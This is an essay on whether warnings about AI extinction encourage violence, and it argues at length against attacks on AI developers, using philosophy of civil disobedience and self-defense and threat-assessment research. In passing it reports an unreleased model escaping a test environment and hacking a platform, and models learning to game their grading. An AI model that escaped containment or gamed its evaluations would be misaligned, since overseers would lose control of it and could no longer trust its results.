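An old objection to Yudkowsky's proposal is that a treaty binds only the countries that sign it. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a forum copy of the Time article, argued that no existing treaty permits members to attack a country outside it unless that country attacks first. He added that Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was illegal even if it was wise. If so, an airstrike on a country that never signed might not be "lawful" force. In a 2023 reply, reproduced in *Eliezer had a response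 on twitter to the criticism*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that laws and treaties rest on force and said people should be honest about the cost.

Yudkowsky's case against individual violence is practical as well as moral. If one executive quit or died, the company would appoint another. Blocking one coal plant keeps some carbon out of the air, but he thinks stopping 5% of AI research would only delay extinction a little. A commenter replied that an attacker may instead aim to make AI executives too frightened to continue. Yudkowsky's point about replacing executives doesn't address this objection. His other argument addresses it better, because he says violence loses a movement the sympathy of the public and politicians, and he thinks only they can stop AI everywhere.

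None of this shows how a distressed reader would understand the Time article. But someone who followed Yudkowsky's proposal would lobby for a treaty, and he has repeatedly told his followers that an attack would hurt their cause.

### Calls to slow down

During 2026, company leaders began to sound more like their critics. Abrams (2026) noted in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that Anthropic had called for slower AI development worldwide so that humans would not lose control of AI. In late July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI froze some experiments and paused a major training run. In August, Altman told Time magazine that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum," according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). The models'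 behavior seems to have influenced his change of tone more than the attack on his home did.

By September, leaders of several companies had publicly supported slowing down. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could discuss safety, and Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. That month, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

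These statements make it harder to dismiss a slowdown as an extremist demand. They may also calm people by showing that someone with power shares their fear. But they could have the opposite effect if the companies endorse a slowdown and then carry on as before.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." Forbes Australia reported that his concern was that training rewards models for high scores, and they are learning to game the grading. His warning was as frightening as most things protesters say, so a rule against alarming predictions would forbid it too. But he described a risk rather than a certainty, gave a technical reason, and had helped develop the methods he was warning about.

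### Violent metaphors

The closest experimental evidence on whether political language encourages violence is in *Fueling the Fire* (2014), by the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe. It reports two survey experiments in which participants saw nearly identical political messages. Kalmoe randomly assigned them to see either mild combat metaphors, such as a politician "fighting" for a cause, or nonviolent synonyms. He then asked about their support for violence against political leaders.

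The violent words increased support among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults, but not among readers overall. This fits Weiss-Blatt's idea that the same words can affect a vulnerable minority but not most people. Careless answers inflate many polls about violence, but they are less of a problem here because random assignment should put about as many careless people in each group.

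But like the protest experiments, Kalmoe's experiments measured immediate opinions, not behavior. He also tested the kind of fighting metaphor in "join the fight to save jobs," not literal warnings like "AI may kill everyone," so his results may be more relevant to an ordinary campaign speech than to Yudkowsky's book. Altman's essay uses such a metaphor when he asks for calm, hoping for fewer explosions in homes, "figuratively and literally."

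No experiment could measure the outcome people fear most, which is that warnings about AI lead someone to attempt an attack. Suppose a warning reaches 50 million people and raises each person's chance of attempting an attack by one in ten million a year. That would cause five extra attacks a year, but researchers would have to follow tens of millions of people to detect the effect. The public record contains one attack on an AI executive since 2023 that was linked to fear of extinction. Any average effect must therefore be tiny, though it could still lead to a death if the audience is large enough.

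### Stochastic terrorism

People who argue that rhetoric encourages violence sometimes use the term "stochastic terrorism," where "stochastic" means random. The idea is that if a prominent speaker keeps vilifying a person or group in front of a large audience, somebody will probably attack the target, although nobody can predict who or when.

In a much-shared post that Zvi reprints, the writer Tenobrus called the concept unfalsifiable and said people use it to blame opponents for acts that have nothing to do with them. Tenobrus objected equally to conservatives and progressives using it against each other. Somebody replied with the line attributed to King Henry II before his knights killed the archbishop Thomas Becket, "who will rid me of this troublesome priest." Tenobrus answered that this was plain incitement and needed no special theory.

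The complaint is fair when people use the term after a single attack, because any attack seems to confirm the claim and a year without one would not refute it. Researchers could test a statistical version, for example by counting the threats a public official receives before and after a famous person denounces them. Nobody seems to have published such a count for AI executives, and even a clear rise in threats would not show how many of the senders were dangerous.

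A warning about superintelligence also doesn't fit the definition, because it doesn't vilify anyone. Daily accusations that Altman is a mass murderer would fit much better. Andreessen's claim about legal responsibility is weaker still. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, American courts have let the government punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent illegal action and is likely to succeed. Predicting that AI will cause human extinction falls far short of that standard.

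Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, writes that people aren't morally or legally responsible for violence they neither encouraged nor intended, but that their words may still make it more likely. If so, a conscientious speaker would want to know and might choose different words.

### What Moreno-Gama's reading shows

The best evidence for Weiss-Blatt's view comes from Moreno-Gama. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), the document police found on him discussed "our impending extinction." In December 2025 he had posted on PauseAI's server that "we are close to midnight" and that it was time to act. Before the attack he told reporters making a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race," according to Abrams. Together, these statements make it very likely that fear of extinction was part of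 his motive.

He had cited Elon Musk's warnings in his essays, and RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) says that the document also quotes Amodei on "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and on a 25% chance that things go very badly. No other published account seems to confirm the Amodei quotations, so they rest on one opinion column. If the column is right, he found support for his fears in the words of the industry's own leaders, though this doesn't show who frightened him. The phrase about geniuses comes from an essay that is mostly about AI's benefits, which suggests that writers have little control over what a frightened reader takes from their work.

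Moreno-Gama's posts do not show that his reading about AI risk came before his fear. Weiss-Blatt saw in them a long process of radicalization shaped by talk of existential risk, but Zvi points out that Moreno-Gama may have joined PauseAI's server because he was already afraid. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told The Straits Times that "lone wolf" is a misleading label for such attackers because they belong to a "digital ecosystem." Moreno-Gama did belong to one, but the groups he found there discouraged violence. PauseAI's moderators warned him about an ambiguous message, and Stop AI told him that talk of violence would get him banned.

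Moreno-Gama also wrote about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs," according to The Week. Luigi Mangione's alleged victim ran a health insurer, so that case had nothing to do with superintelligence. Moreno-Gama may have taken his fear of AI from one set of people and the idea of attacking an executive from another. If so, milder warnings about AI would not have changed the second influence. His lawyers say he was in acute psychosis, which makes it even harder to tell what effect different language would have had.

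Abrams's second case is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. Its leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence. The dead included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, so the case is weak evidence that fear of AI leads people to attack those who build it.

Warnings of extinction also can't explain most of the hostility toward local officials. The note at Ron Gibson's door mentioned only data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative had counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers in the year before the attack on Altman. Zvi expects that over the next several years most violence connected with worries about AI will have nothing to do with extinction.

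### Danger, certainty, blame and despair

A speaker can describe a danger without calling it certain, blaming a particular person or suggesting that peaceful methods are useless. These choices probably carry different risks of encouraging violence, but much of the debate groups them together as "rhetoric".

Warnings about the danger are the hardest part of the critics' language to give up. If a warning is true, people need to hear it, and if it is false, others can rebut it only if someone states it openly. Yudkowsky argues that society shouldn't let one disturbed person's possible reaction decide what everyone else may discuss. Zvi would allow any statement of the form "if someone builds this, everyone dies," provided the speaker believes it.

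Certainty that catastrophe is coming adds urgency. Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary rules no longer apply, as followers of the Islamic State did. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be more than 100 million adults, almost all of them peaceful, so apocalyptic belief alone must be a poor predictor of violence. Moreno-Gama told the podcast that extinction was likely, not certain. Still, listeners gain little more from a claim such as Stop AI's 99% than from the phrase "a serious risk".

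Companies make a different claim of certainty when they say that nobody can stop AI. Telling people that the technology is dangerous and coming regardless leaves them much less to do than a warning about what will happen if it is built, which they can act on by not building it.

Blaming individuals is most obviously connected to attacks, because it gives an attacker a target, which general fear does not. Zvi wants people worried about AI to stop calling anyone a murderer or evil, even if they think it's accurate, and to stop suggesting that AI labs brought violence on themselves. In 2025, a Stop AI protester called a conference speaker a murderer. Some of the industry's supporters have behaved no better. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that an investor had called for violence against him.

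PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, the group led by Elmore. PauseAI's principles say that "we do not attack their character" and treat such attacks as incompatible with nonviolence. Several commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* thought this went too far, because the public needs to judge whether powerful people are honest. One commenter said Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers. Another answered that wanting the state to prosecute people who endanger everyone is not a call for violence.

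A third commenter suggested that organizations should discuss only what a company did and let individuals say whom they distrust. This seems a sensible compromise, since a critic could say that OpenAI's board fired Altman and that he returned, without calling him evil. It would also protect reporting such as the New Yorker profile, which concerned a powerful man's conduct. Publishing a threatened person's home address is much more clearly dangerous than criticizing their character, and it adds nothing to the argument.

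The most dangerous message may be that peaceful methods have failed. Just Security, a law and policy website, gives an example from outside AI. After politicians told supporters that elections were rigged, a man at a rally in Idaho asked how many elections their opponents would steal "before we kill these people?" Similarly, Kirchner reportedly told a colleague that the nonviolence ship had sailed. These are only two cases, and neither man is known to have attacked a political opponent, but both gave the failure of peaceful methods as the reason for considering violence.

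Some opponents of AI regulation use the same message as a taunt. They tell people who fear extinction that if they really believed in the danger they would bomb a data center, and that not doing so proves they are cowards or frauds. The next section examines whether that reasoning is sound. Saying this to strangers, some of whom may be mentally ill, is more reckless than anything in Yudkowsky's article. Yudkowsky advises young readers to notice that the people taunting them expect to benefit from the violence.

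Companies' actions can close off peaceful methods more effectively than their words. Platformer lists OpenAI's lobbying against a California safety bill and its support for an Illinois bill to limit its own liability. Wright adds that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $50 million to a political group that works against AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Wright sees no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments influenced the attacker more than the impression that rich men were keeping those arguments out of politics did. He calls this speculation, and nothing Moreno-Gama is known to have written mentions lobbying.

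Opponents of data centers have now won dozens of moratoriums by voting. People who fear extinction from AI have gained much less from being patient, because Congress has passed no law that limits how powerful AI can become.

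## The moral arguments over lawbreaking and violence

Stop AI defends blocking the entrance to a company's offices but condemns attacking its staff. Some critics call this position incoherent. They argue that if AI is as dangerous as these activists believe, they should be willing to use force, and that if they aren't, they don't really believe it. But the reasons that might justify a sit-in don't extend to arson, and the case for attacking AI executives fails even if AI is as dangerous as the activists believe.

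### When people may break the law

The American philosopher John Rawls developed the best-known theory of civil disobedience. He meant it for a "nearly just" democracy, one that mostly works but still permits some serious injustices. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, describes civil disobedience as open, nonviolent lawbreaking that appeals to the majority's sense of justice. By accepting the penalty, protesters show that they are sincere and still respect the legal system as a whole.

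Rawls set three conditions for justified civil disobedience. The injustice must be clear and serious, which usually means some people lack basic liberties or fair opportunities. Ordinary political appeals must have failed, although protesters needn't have tried every legal remedy. And when many groups have equally strong grievances, they may have to limit their combined lawbreaking so that it doesn't damage a constitution they support. Rawls would not normally allow civil disobedience over economic policy, because judging whether such a policy is unjust depends partly on "theoretical and speculative beliefs."

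Martin Luther King defended his own lawbreaking in his 1963 "Letter from Birmingham Jail". He argued that people have a moral responsibility to disobey unjust laws, such as those a white majority imposed on Black citizens but not on itself. Many of those citizens could not vote for the legislators who made the laws. He also argued that officials can apply a fair law unjustly, as Birmingham's did when they jailed him for marching without a permit. He expected protesters to check the facts, try to negotiate and prepare themselves not to hit back before breaking the law. He said they should then break it openly and be willing to accept the penalty.

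Rawls cited King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail" as expressing a view similar to his own, but King was more comfortable with pressure. He wanted protests to create so much tension that officials who had refused to negotiate would have to.

The philosopher Candice Delmas goes further than either. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also oblige people to resist injustice. They may sometimes do so in "uncivil" ways, such as secretly helping migrants or leaking government documents. *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (Bertram, 2018) contrasts her position with the standard view, which presupposes a nearly just society.

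### A blocked office door

The blockade for which a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn fits Rawls's definition of civil disobedience well. Stop AI had published its plans, the protesters waited for the police, and Kaufmyn went to jail. Rawls also allows protesters to break a trespass law they don't object to in order to protest something else.

It is harder to show that OpenAI was committing a clear injustice. Killing everyone would violate people's rights more completely than denying them a vote, but the claim that AI is likely to do so is the kind of disputed forecast that Rawls wanted to keep out of civil disobedience. An activist's best answer is that the injustice is already happening, because a few companies are exposing everyone to a risk of death without asking them. Sam Altman has conceded that a few laboratories shouldn't make the most important decisions about AI. But people impose small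 risks on each other all the time, by driving for instance, so this answer also depends on how large the risk is.

Delmas's duty to help people in danger doesn't avoid the problem either. A passerby may break a window to rescue a child from a burning house, but only if she has some evidence of a fire, such as smoke.

Critics of the blockade also object that it overrides a democratic process that is still open. OpenAI's business is legal, and elected legislators could restrict or ban it. If 20 people can shut its doors because they are sure they are right, they have a veto that other citizens lack. Opponents of abortion who blockade clinics are just as sure that they are preventing deaths, so anyone who defends Stop AI's blockade because the protesters were sincere has to accept the clinic blockades too. King's situation was different because Birmingham's Black residents were largely shut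 out of elections. Kaufmyn could vote, and opponents of data centers have shown that voting can stop construction.

The objection is weaker against a brief, symbolic blockade. The protesters chained the door of a closed office, so they vetoed nothing. But Stop AI has had two different aims for its blockades. One is to get arrested sitting down so that voters will notice, which is civil disobedience in Rawls's sense. The other is to barricade offices until a company gives up, which is coercion. Rawls classed that separately as militant obstruction, and the democratic objection applies to it in full. He wrote that civil disobedience may warn people but "is not itself a threat." PauseAI US, which forbids all lawbreaking, made a similar distinction when it described its aim as delivering "a moral message, never a threat" in a statement posted online with a WIRED report about the 2025 threat to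 OpenAI.

It is also debatable whether lawful appeals had failed. Stop AI began its blockades in September 2024, only 18 months after the open letter calling for a pause. Rawls thought protesters could stop relying on normal appeals once the majority had proved immovable or apathetic. Most Americans now say AI is developing too fast, which suggests they can be persuaded. An activist could reply that public sympathy is worth little while Congress does nothing, and that reply gets stronger with each year of inaction.

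The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* records the objection that Rawls defined the practice so narrowly that most acts meeting his conditions are bound to look justified. A later version of the entry notes that some people break the law to protect their own interests, such as residents fighting a highway through their neighborhood. Many opponents of data centers are in that position. Their concern for their own water and electricity bills doesn't make the protest wrong, but it makes the protest harder to present as a selfless act of conscience.

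The protesters may also deserve leniency even if they were wrong. Brownlee (2023), in *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, sets out a possible legal excuse for nonviolent climate activists who act from deep conviction. She thinks it suits civil disobedience especially well, because people who break the law openly take risks for what they believe. Such an excuse would depend on whether Kaufmyn was sincere, not on whether her forecast was right. That seems a fair way to judge a short blockade that hurt nobody, but a campaign to shut a company down by force would need a much stronger defense.

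### The case for sabotage

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, made the best-known recent case for property damage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), a book about climate protest. He argues that decades of peaceful protest have not stopped companies from building new coal plants and pipelines, that the resulting emissions kill people, and that owning the equipment doesn't give anyone the right to cause those deaths. He wants activists to damage new fossil fuel equipment so that investors see it as too risky. He also points out that some movements people now admire destroyed property. British suffragettes broke windows and burned buildings, and opponents of apartheid used sabotage. Malm accepts that destroying property is a form of violence, but he considers it very different from hurting people, which he rules out.

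Even someone who accepts Malm's argument for sabotaging pipelines has reason to reject it when applied to AI. Closing one coal plant prevents some harm, but wrecking one data center would hardly delay superintelligence, because the owner's customers could rent computing power elsewhere.

The risk to people is also hard to control, because data centers serve many customers at once and a saboteur outside the building can't know who depends on it. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay written before the attack on Altman's home, warns that damage could spread to hospitals and emergency services that use the same cloud providers.

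Sabotage can also damage a movement's reputation for decades. *You can't trust violence* points out that environmentalists have been overwhelmingly peaceful, but a few arson attacks and cases of tree-spiking, some of which injured people, were enough to put the word "ecoterrorist" into the language. A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* doubted that the harm would spread so far, because the public can tell the most extreme environmental groups from the mainstream. People can sometimes make that distinction, but after the Barcelona riots many apparently blamed a movement that had not taken part.

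Secrecy is a further moral problem, because someone who plans to sabotage again has to hide. They can't defend their actions in open court as King and Kaufmyn did, and nobody can question their reasons beforehand. Rawls accepted that militant resistance could be right under a deeply unjust regime, and Stop AI once called the US government tyrannical. But its members took their case to a San Francisco jury and now lobby the city's supervisors, neither of which would make much sense under a tyranny.

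### "Why not use force?"

People have put the challenge to those who fear extinction many times, usually as a taunt. Written out in full, it goes something like this:

1. If companies build superintelligence, it will probably kill everyone.
2. They will build it unless somebody stops them.
3. People may use force against someone who is about to kill others.
4. Attacking people who build AI would prevent the catastrophe or make it less likely.
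5. Nothing less harmful would work as well.
6. Therefore, it is permissible to attack people who build AI.

Some people argue that anyone who believes AI will cause human extinction should support violence to prevent it. Few of those who make this argument in public want anyone to support violence. Zvi collected examples after the April attack. In one, a critic called it "not coherent" to believe that Altman will cause human extinction while opposing the use of force to stop him.

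Some people argue that fears about superintelligence must be unfounded because they could justify violence. *Taking political violence seriously*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, describes a friend who insisted that superintelligence must be impossible and said that if he believed in it, he would want to kill everyone working on it. His reaction is a reason to fear the belief, but it is not evidence that the belief is false. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky mocks this reasoning by imagining that the laws of physics prevent any fact from being true if somebody could use it to argue for violence.

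When an argument leads to a false conclusion, at least one premise must be wrong, but not necessarily the one about extinction. Someone can be almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and still reject the claims that attacks would help and that there is no better option.

### Who could be a legitimate target

Philosophers usually test defensive violence by asking whether the target is liable to it and whether it is necessary, proportionate and capable of averting the threat. Someone is liable to a harm if, because of what he has done, he has lost the right not to suffer it. A man trying to murder you is liable to defensive violence, unlike a bystander.

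Jeff McMahan, an influential philosopher of self-defense, thinks people can be liable to be harmed in self-defense without being to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates his view with a careful driver whose car goes out of control. McMahan holds that the pedestrian in her path may kill her to save himself, because she chose to do something she knew could be dangerous. Other philosophers find this much too harsh on someone who did nothing wrong.

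McMahan's view is the most promising for someone who wants to treat AI executives as legitimate targets. Several of them have signed a statement about the risk of extinction, so they can't claim they had no idea. But unlike the driver, who is about to hit someone, an AI executive is contributing, along with thousands of others, to a system that doesn't exist yet and may never kill anyone. If it turns out to be safe, or a government stops it in time, there was no lethal threat and the executive had the same right to life as anyone else. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, classes people who reasonably but wrongly think a risky activity will do no harm as only "minimally responsible." Some executives may have been reckless instead, but a stranger reading the news can't judge which ones.

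McMahan's view also counts against an attacker who is mistaken about the threat. In one of his examples, a homeowner takes aim at a man at her door who looks exactly like an escaped murderer but is the murderer's innocent twin. Her mistake is reasonable, but on McMahan's account she poses an unjust threat, so the twin may defend himself against her. By the same reasoning, a man who firebombs a house to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen poses an unjust threat, however sincere his fear.

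Bystanders are not liable to be harmed on any of these accounts. McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than inflict a lesser injury on a bystander. Prosecutors say that a security guard was at Altman's house on the night of the attack. The guard had no part in deciding what OpenAI builds.

### Whether an attack could avert the danger

The claim that an attack would help is the weakest part of the argument for violence. Frowe, in *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, sets out an account on which force counts as defensive only if it is a way of averting a threat, though it need not be the least harmful way. Her co-written encyclopedia entry gives the example of a man who has already swallowed a lethal dose of poison. Killing the poisoner can't save him, so on this account she is not liable to defensive killing, even though she is guilty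 of murder.

An executive's death would leave rival companies free to carry on. Yudkowsky adds that companies want more computer chips than they can get, so if one developer collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used, and the chipmaker Nvidia would still sell every chip it could make.

An attack also fails the test of necessity. Defenders have to compare their options, including how likely each is to work, and choose the least harmful, giving the most weight to harm to innocent people. *Taking political violence seriously* compares the options on the attacker's own terms, setting aside the immorality of killing, and concludes that even coordinated violence would be harder to carry out successfully than a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Supporters of a ban can work in the open, recruit anyone and begin with smaller laws. A ban may still be unlikely, but that doesn't make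 violence more likely to succeed.

The case for an attack depends on how much it would change the probability of extinction, not on how high that probability is. Proportionality seems to be the argument's strongest point because almost any harm looks small beside the death of eight billion people, but an attack could also make extinction more likely. Raising the probability by one in a million would mean 8,000 more deaths in expectation, and lowering it by the same amount would save 8,000 lives. Enormous stakes therefore increase the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success, and they give no reason to act until someone knows which effect an attack would have. Nate Soares, who heads Yudkowsky's institute, made the point in a reply that Zvi quotes: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

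*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many ways an attack could increase the danger. Politicians might refuse to meet anyone who talks about extinction. China, whose cooperation a treaty would need, might break off contact with the movement. Companies might shut out independent auditors and treat worried employees as security risks. Frightened executives might hurry to finish before their enemies could stop them. The essay doesn't estimate how likely each of these predictions is. They are also one-sided, because its author decided not to present the strongest argument for violence in case somebody quoted it out of context.

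A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read about protests. Nonviolent protest improved opinions of the cause by 0.25 standard deviations, while violent protest had no clear effect (−0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12). The commenter put the probability that violent protests don't work at 80%, but the probability that they backfire at only 40%. The proportionality argument against killing doesn't require proof of a backlash, because a killing that achieves nothing is already disproportionate.

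A reader of *Terrorism is bad actually*, another essay against attacks, raised a harder case, in which extinction is close and international cooperation is hopeless. The reader asked whether violence might then give the people one loves "a month or two of normalcy", or at least let someone die fighting. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a man is surrounded by killers who will certainly kill him. Many people think he may shoot back even though it can't save him, and some explain this by saying he is defending his honor.

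That man has nothing left to lose, and he can see the people who are about to shoot him. Someone worried about AI has neither excuse, because nobody knows that extinction is certain or that every government will refuse to act. An attack could spoil other people's chances of preventing extinction, and it might not even delay the companies if they respond by working faster. The reader who raised the case also thought it more honorable not to resort to violence. People who want to make a final protest can do so without killing anyone, as Guido Reichstadter did with his hunger strike.

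### If violence worked

Some critics reply that all these reasons depend on circumstances. If people reject violence only because it would fail, they would presumably support it if it worked. One commenter quoted by Zvi argued that Yudkowsky's views therefore "justify violence of any kind."

Yudkowsky denies this. When someone asked whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI, he replied that he hadn't said so and linked to his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)." The essay argues that evolution has made people prone to believe they are serving the greater good when they harm others for personal gain. Anyone who concludes that they must kill for humanity's sake should therefore suspect their own reasoning.

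Zvi thinks murder would be wrong even if it were effective. He says writers focus on its ineffectiveness because that is less obvious than its immorality, which nearly everyone already accepts. He also finds it absurd to treat people as potential murderers just because they didn't state the right objection in the right words.

*Taking political violence seriously* faults him for writing that political violence is never acceptable, and argues that even a just law ultimately depends on force. It also criticizes Yudkowsky for comparing an attack on AI researchers to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. Nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, but researchers do build AI, so the comparison is unlikely to impress someone tempted by violence.

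A better answer starts from the victim's rights. People who think an attack could work usually imagine that it would frighten other researchers into quitting. The attacker would then be using the victim to control other people, rather than acting to stop anything the victim is doing. The encyclopedia entry on self-defense notes that many philosophers consider it harder to justify harming someone as a means, and McMahan has suggested that this may limit what one may do even to a person who is liable to be harmed. Even if fear slowed some researchers down, the victim would have a strong complaint about being killed to send them a message.

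Most philosophers don't regard rights as absolute. Many would permit killing one person if it were certain to save everyone and nothing else could. As critics point out, only a pacifist can completely avoid this admission. But it concerns an imaginary case in which someone knows the future, knows the attack will work and has no lawful alternative. Accepting violence in that case doesn't make it reasonable to let individuals decide for themselves when to use it in real ones.

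The rule of law is a reason to reject violence whether or not a particular attack would succeed. *Terrorism is bad actually* points out that because the state has a monopoly on violence, a weak person can sue a strong one, or even the government, and win. Many people have been sure they were saving the world, and some were right. If all of them had used violence, everyone would have lost the protection of a system that settles disputes by argument. An attacker wants an exception for his own cause that he would never grant to his opponents. A few supporters of faster AI development already say that anyone who delays a cure for disease is a murderer, so they could claim the same exception.

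Commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* pointed out that states can also be lawless. Parliament fought Charles I because he had violated English law, and the American revolutionaries had no representatives in the parliament that taxed them. Another commenter asked what people should do if AI companies buy enough influence to block any law. Wealthy companies do distort politics, but opponents of AI can still vote, sue, strike, publish and run for office. The rule-of-law argument is weaker where people can do none of those things.

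### The unilateralist's curse

Letting people judge for themselves when violence is justified is dangerous even if nearly all of them judge well, because a large group is likely to include someone who judges badly. Suppose 1,000 people fear extinction from AI, and each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly deciding that violence is justified. If they decide independently, the chance that all 1,000 avoid the mistake is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one person makes it is about 99.3%.

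The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people could each take an action alone and the others could not undo it. Even if most of them are sensible and well-informed, whether the action happens depends on the person who thinks most favorably of it, and that person is especially likely to be mistaken.

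Better judgment helps little. If each person's chance of error fell by half, to 0.25%, the chance that at least one person would err would still be about 92%. To bring that chance below 1%, each person would have to err less than about once in 100,000 times.

These numbers are only an illustration. People who read the same essays and talk to each other tend to make mistakes together, which makes it less likely that anyone goes wrong but more likely that several do at once. Most people who decide that violence is justified never act on it. But tens of thousands of people worry about extinction from AI, so even a very low error rate leaves some risk of violence.

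Bostrom and his coauthors recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent, even when their own judgment tells them to act. PauseAI, Stop AI and nearly every prominent writer on extinction risk reject violence. Someone who is alone in thinking an attack is justified should therefore take the disagreement as evidence that he is mistaken, rather than that everyone else lacks courage.

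The curse is also a reason to worry about the companies. If several of them could build it, a single company that wrongly thinks superintelligence is safe would be enough to endanger everyone. Laws that bind every company address that problem, while an attacker adds one more person acting alone on his own judgment.

### Why a firm rule is safer

There may be real exceptions to a firm rule against violence, but people who trust themselves to recognize them will mostly find false ones. Suppose that private violence is justified in one situation out of 10,000, and that people judge correctly 99.5% of the time. Among a million situations, they would recognize nearly all of the 100 real exceptions, but they would also wrongly approve of violence in about 5,000 other situations. About 98% of their judgments that violence was justified would therefore be mistaken. One reply in the LessWrong discussion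 *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo* also argues, without numbers, that people who think their case is an exception are nearly always wrong.

A rule against violence is also easier to enforce. A group can expel someone for advocating violence without first winning an argument about AI forecasts. A person in a mental health crisis may be unable to weigh those forecasts but still able to remember that the group forbids hurting people.

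The unilateralist's curse applies to blockades too, since any few activists can decide on their own to block a door. But a mistaken blockade disrupts some people's afternoon and the police can end it, whereas a mistaken killing is permanent. This is a good reason to leave room for individual conscience in civil disobedience but not in violence.

Critics who say that fear of extinction invites violence are partly right. Someone who cares only about consequences, and who hears only that attacks don't work, may persuade himself that his own attack would be the exception. Opponents of abortion face a similar danger. Many believe that clinics kill children, and although almost all are peaceful, a few have bombed clinics. Activists who describe AI developers as a threat to everyone's lives therefore have good reason to keep explaining why it is wrong to attack those developers.

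Believing in a terrible danger doesn't commit anyone to violence. Yudkowsky compares extinction from AI with nuclear war, which many people after 1945 expected if every country obtained the bomb. Those people spent years building support for treaties that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity. A commenter pointed out that the treaties came only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened governments, and nobody knows whether governments would agree to limit AI without a similar shock.

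## What research and practice say about de-escalation

Almost everyone who fears or resents AI rejects violence, so reducing the danger means noticing the rare person who is moving toward an attack without treating everyone else as a suspect. Protest groups, AI companies and governments have all tried to do this, but hardly anyone has measured whether their methods work.

### What attackers of public figures have in common

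The best-known study of such attackers is the US Secret Service's *Assassination in the United States* (1999), by Robert Fein, a psychologist, and Bryan Vossekuil, an agent. It examined all 83 people then known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, or to have approached one in order to attack. It reported that no single profile fit them. Many had a grievance, and many had been through a personal crisis. Most had planned the attack rather than acting on impulse. Fewer than one in ten had sent a threat to the target or the police.

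Attackers are much more likely to tell people they know about their plans than to threaten the target directly. Threat assessors call this leakage. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in *Bombing Alone* (2014) and found that about 64% had told family or friends what they intended to do. A company that only reads its hate mail may therefore miss the most dangerous people.

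Another common sign is fixation, an obsession with a person or cause that crowds out the rest of someone's life. A 2007 study led by the psychiatrist David James looked at 24 attacks on politicians in Western Europe that were not the work of terrorist groups. Ten of the attackers were psychotic and nine had political motives. The mentally ill attackers, most of whom had given some warning, caused most of the deaths and serious injuries.

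Since 2006, police officers and mental health staff at Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre have tried to get treatment for people who harass or threaten politicians and the royal family before they attack. In a review of 100 early cases, 86 people appeared to be psychotic and 57 went to the hospital. The level of concern fell to low in 80 cases, but the review had no comparison group, so some of these people might have calmed down anyway. Compulsory treatment can also take away the liberty of someone who has committed no crime.

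### Why one warning sign predicts little

Most of these studies start with attackers, so they can't show how well a warning sign would distinguish attackers from other people. Suppose a million people are angry about AI and 10 of them will attack someone. Six of the 10 tell somebody they want to hurt an executive, and so do 1% of the others, who are joking or venting. About 10,000 people would have said this, and only about one in 1,700 of them would go on to attack.

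Looking for two signs narrows the search but misses more attackers. Suppose that 60% of the future attackers and 1% of everyone else have been through a recent personal crisis, whether or not they have talked about hurting anyone. About 104 people would then show both signs, and three or four of them would attack. Investigators could look into 104 people, but they would miss more than half of the attackers. In reality, people in a crisis say more alarming things, so the second sign would narrow the search less than this. Threat assessors therefore treat a sign as a reason to find out more, for example whether someone has bought a weapon or chosen a target.

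Sam Kirchner showed several warning signs in November 2025, when he lost control of the group he had founded, allegedly hit a colleague and renounced nonviolence, but no attack followed. PauseAI's moderators had flagged only one message from Daniel Moreno-Gama in two years, and it was ambiguous. Someone who knew only what the two men's groups could see would probably have worried more about Kirchner.

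### Theories of anti-technology violence

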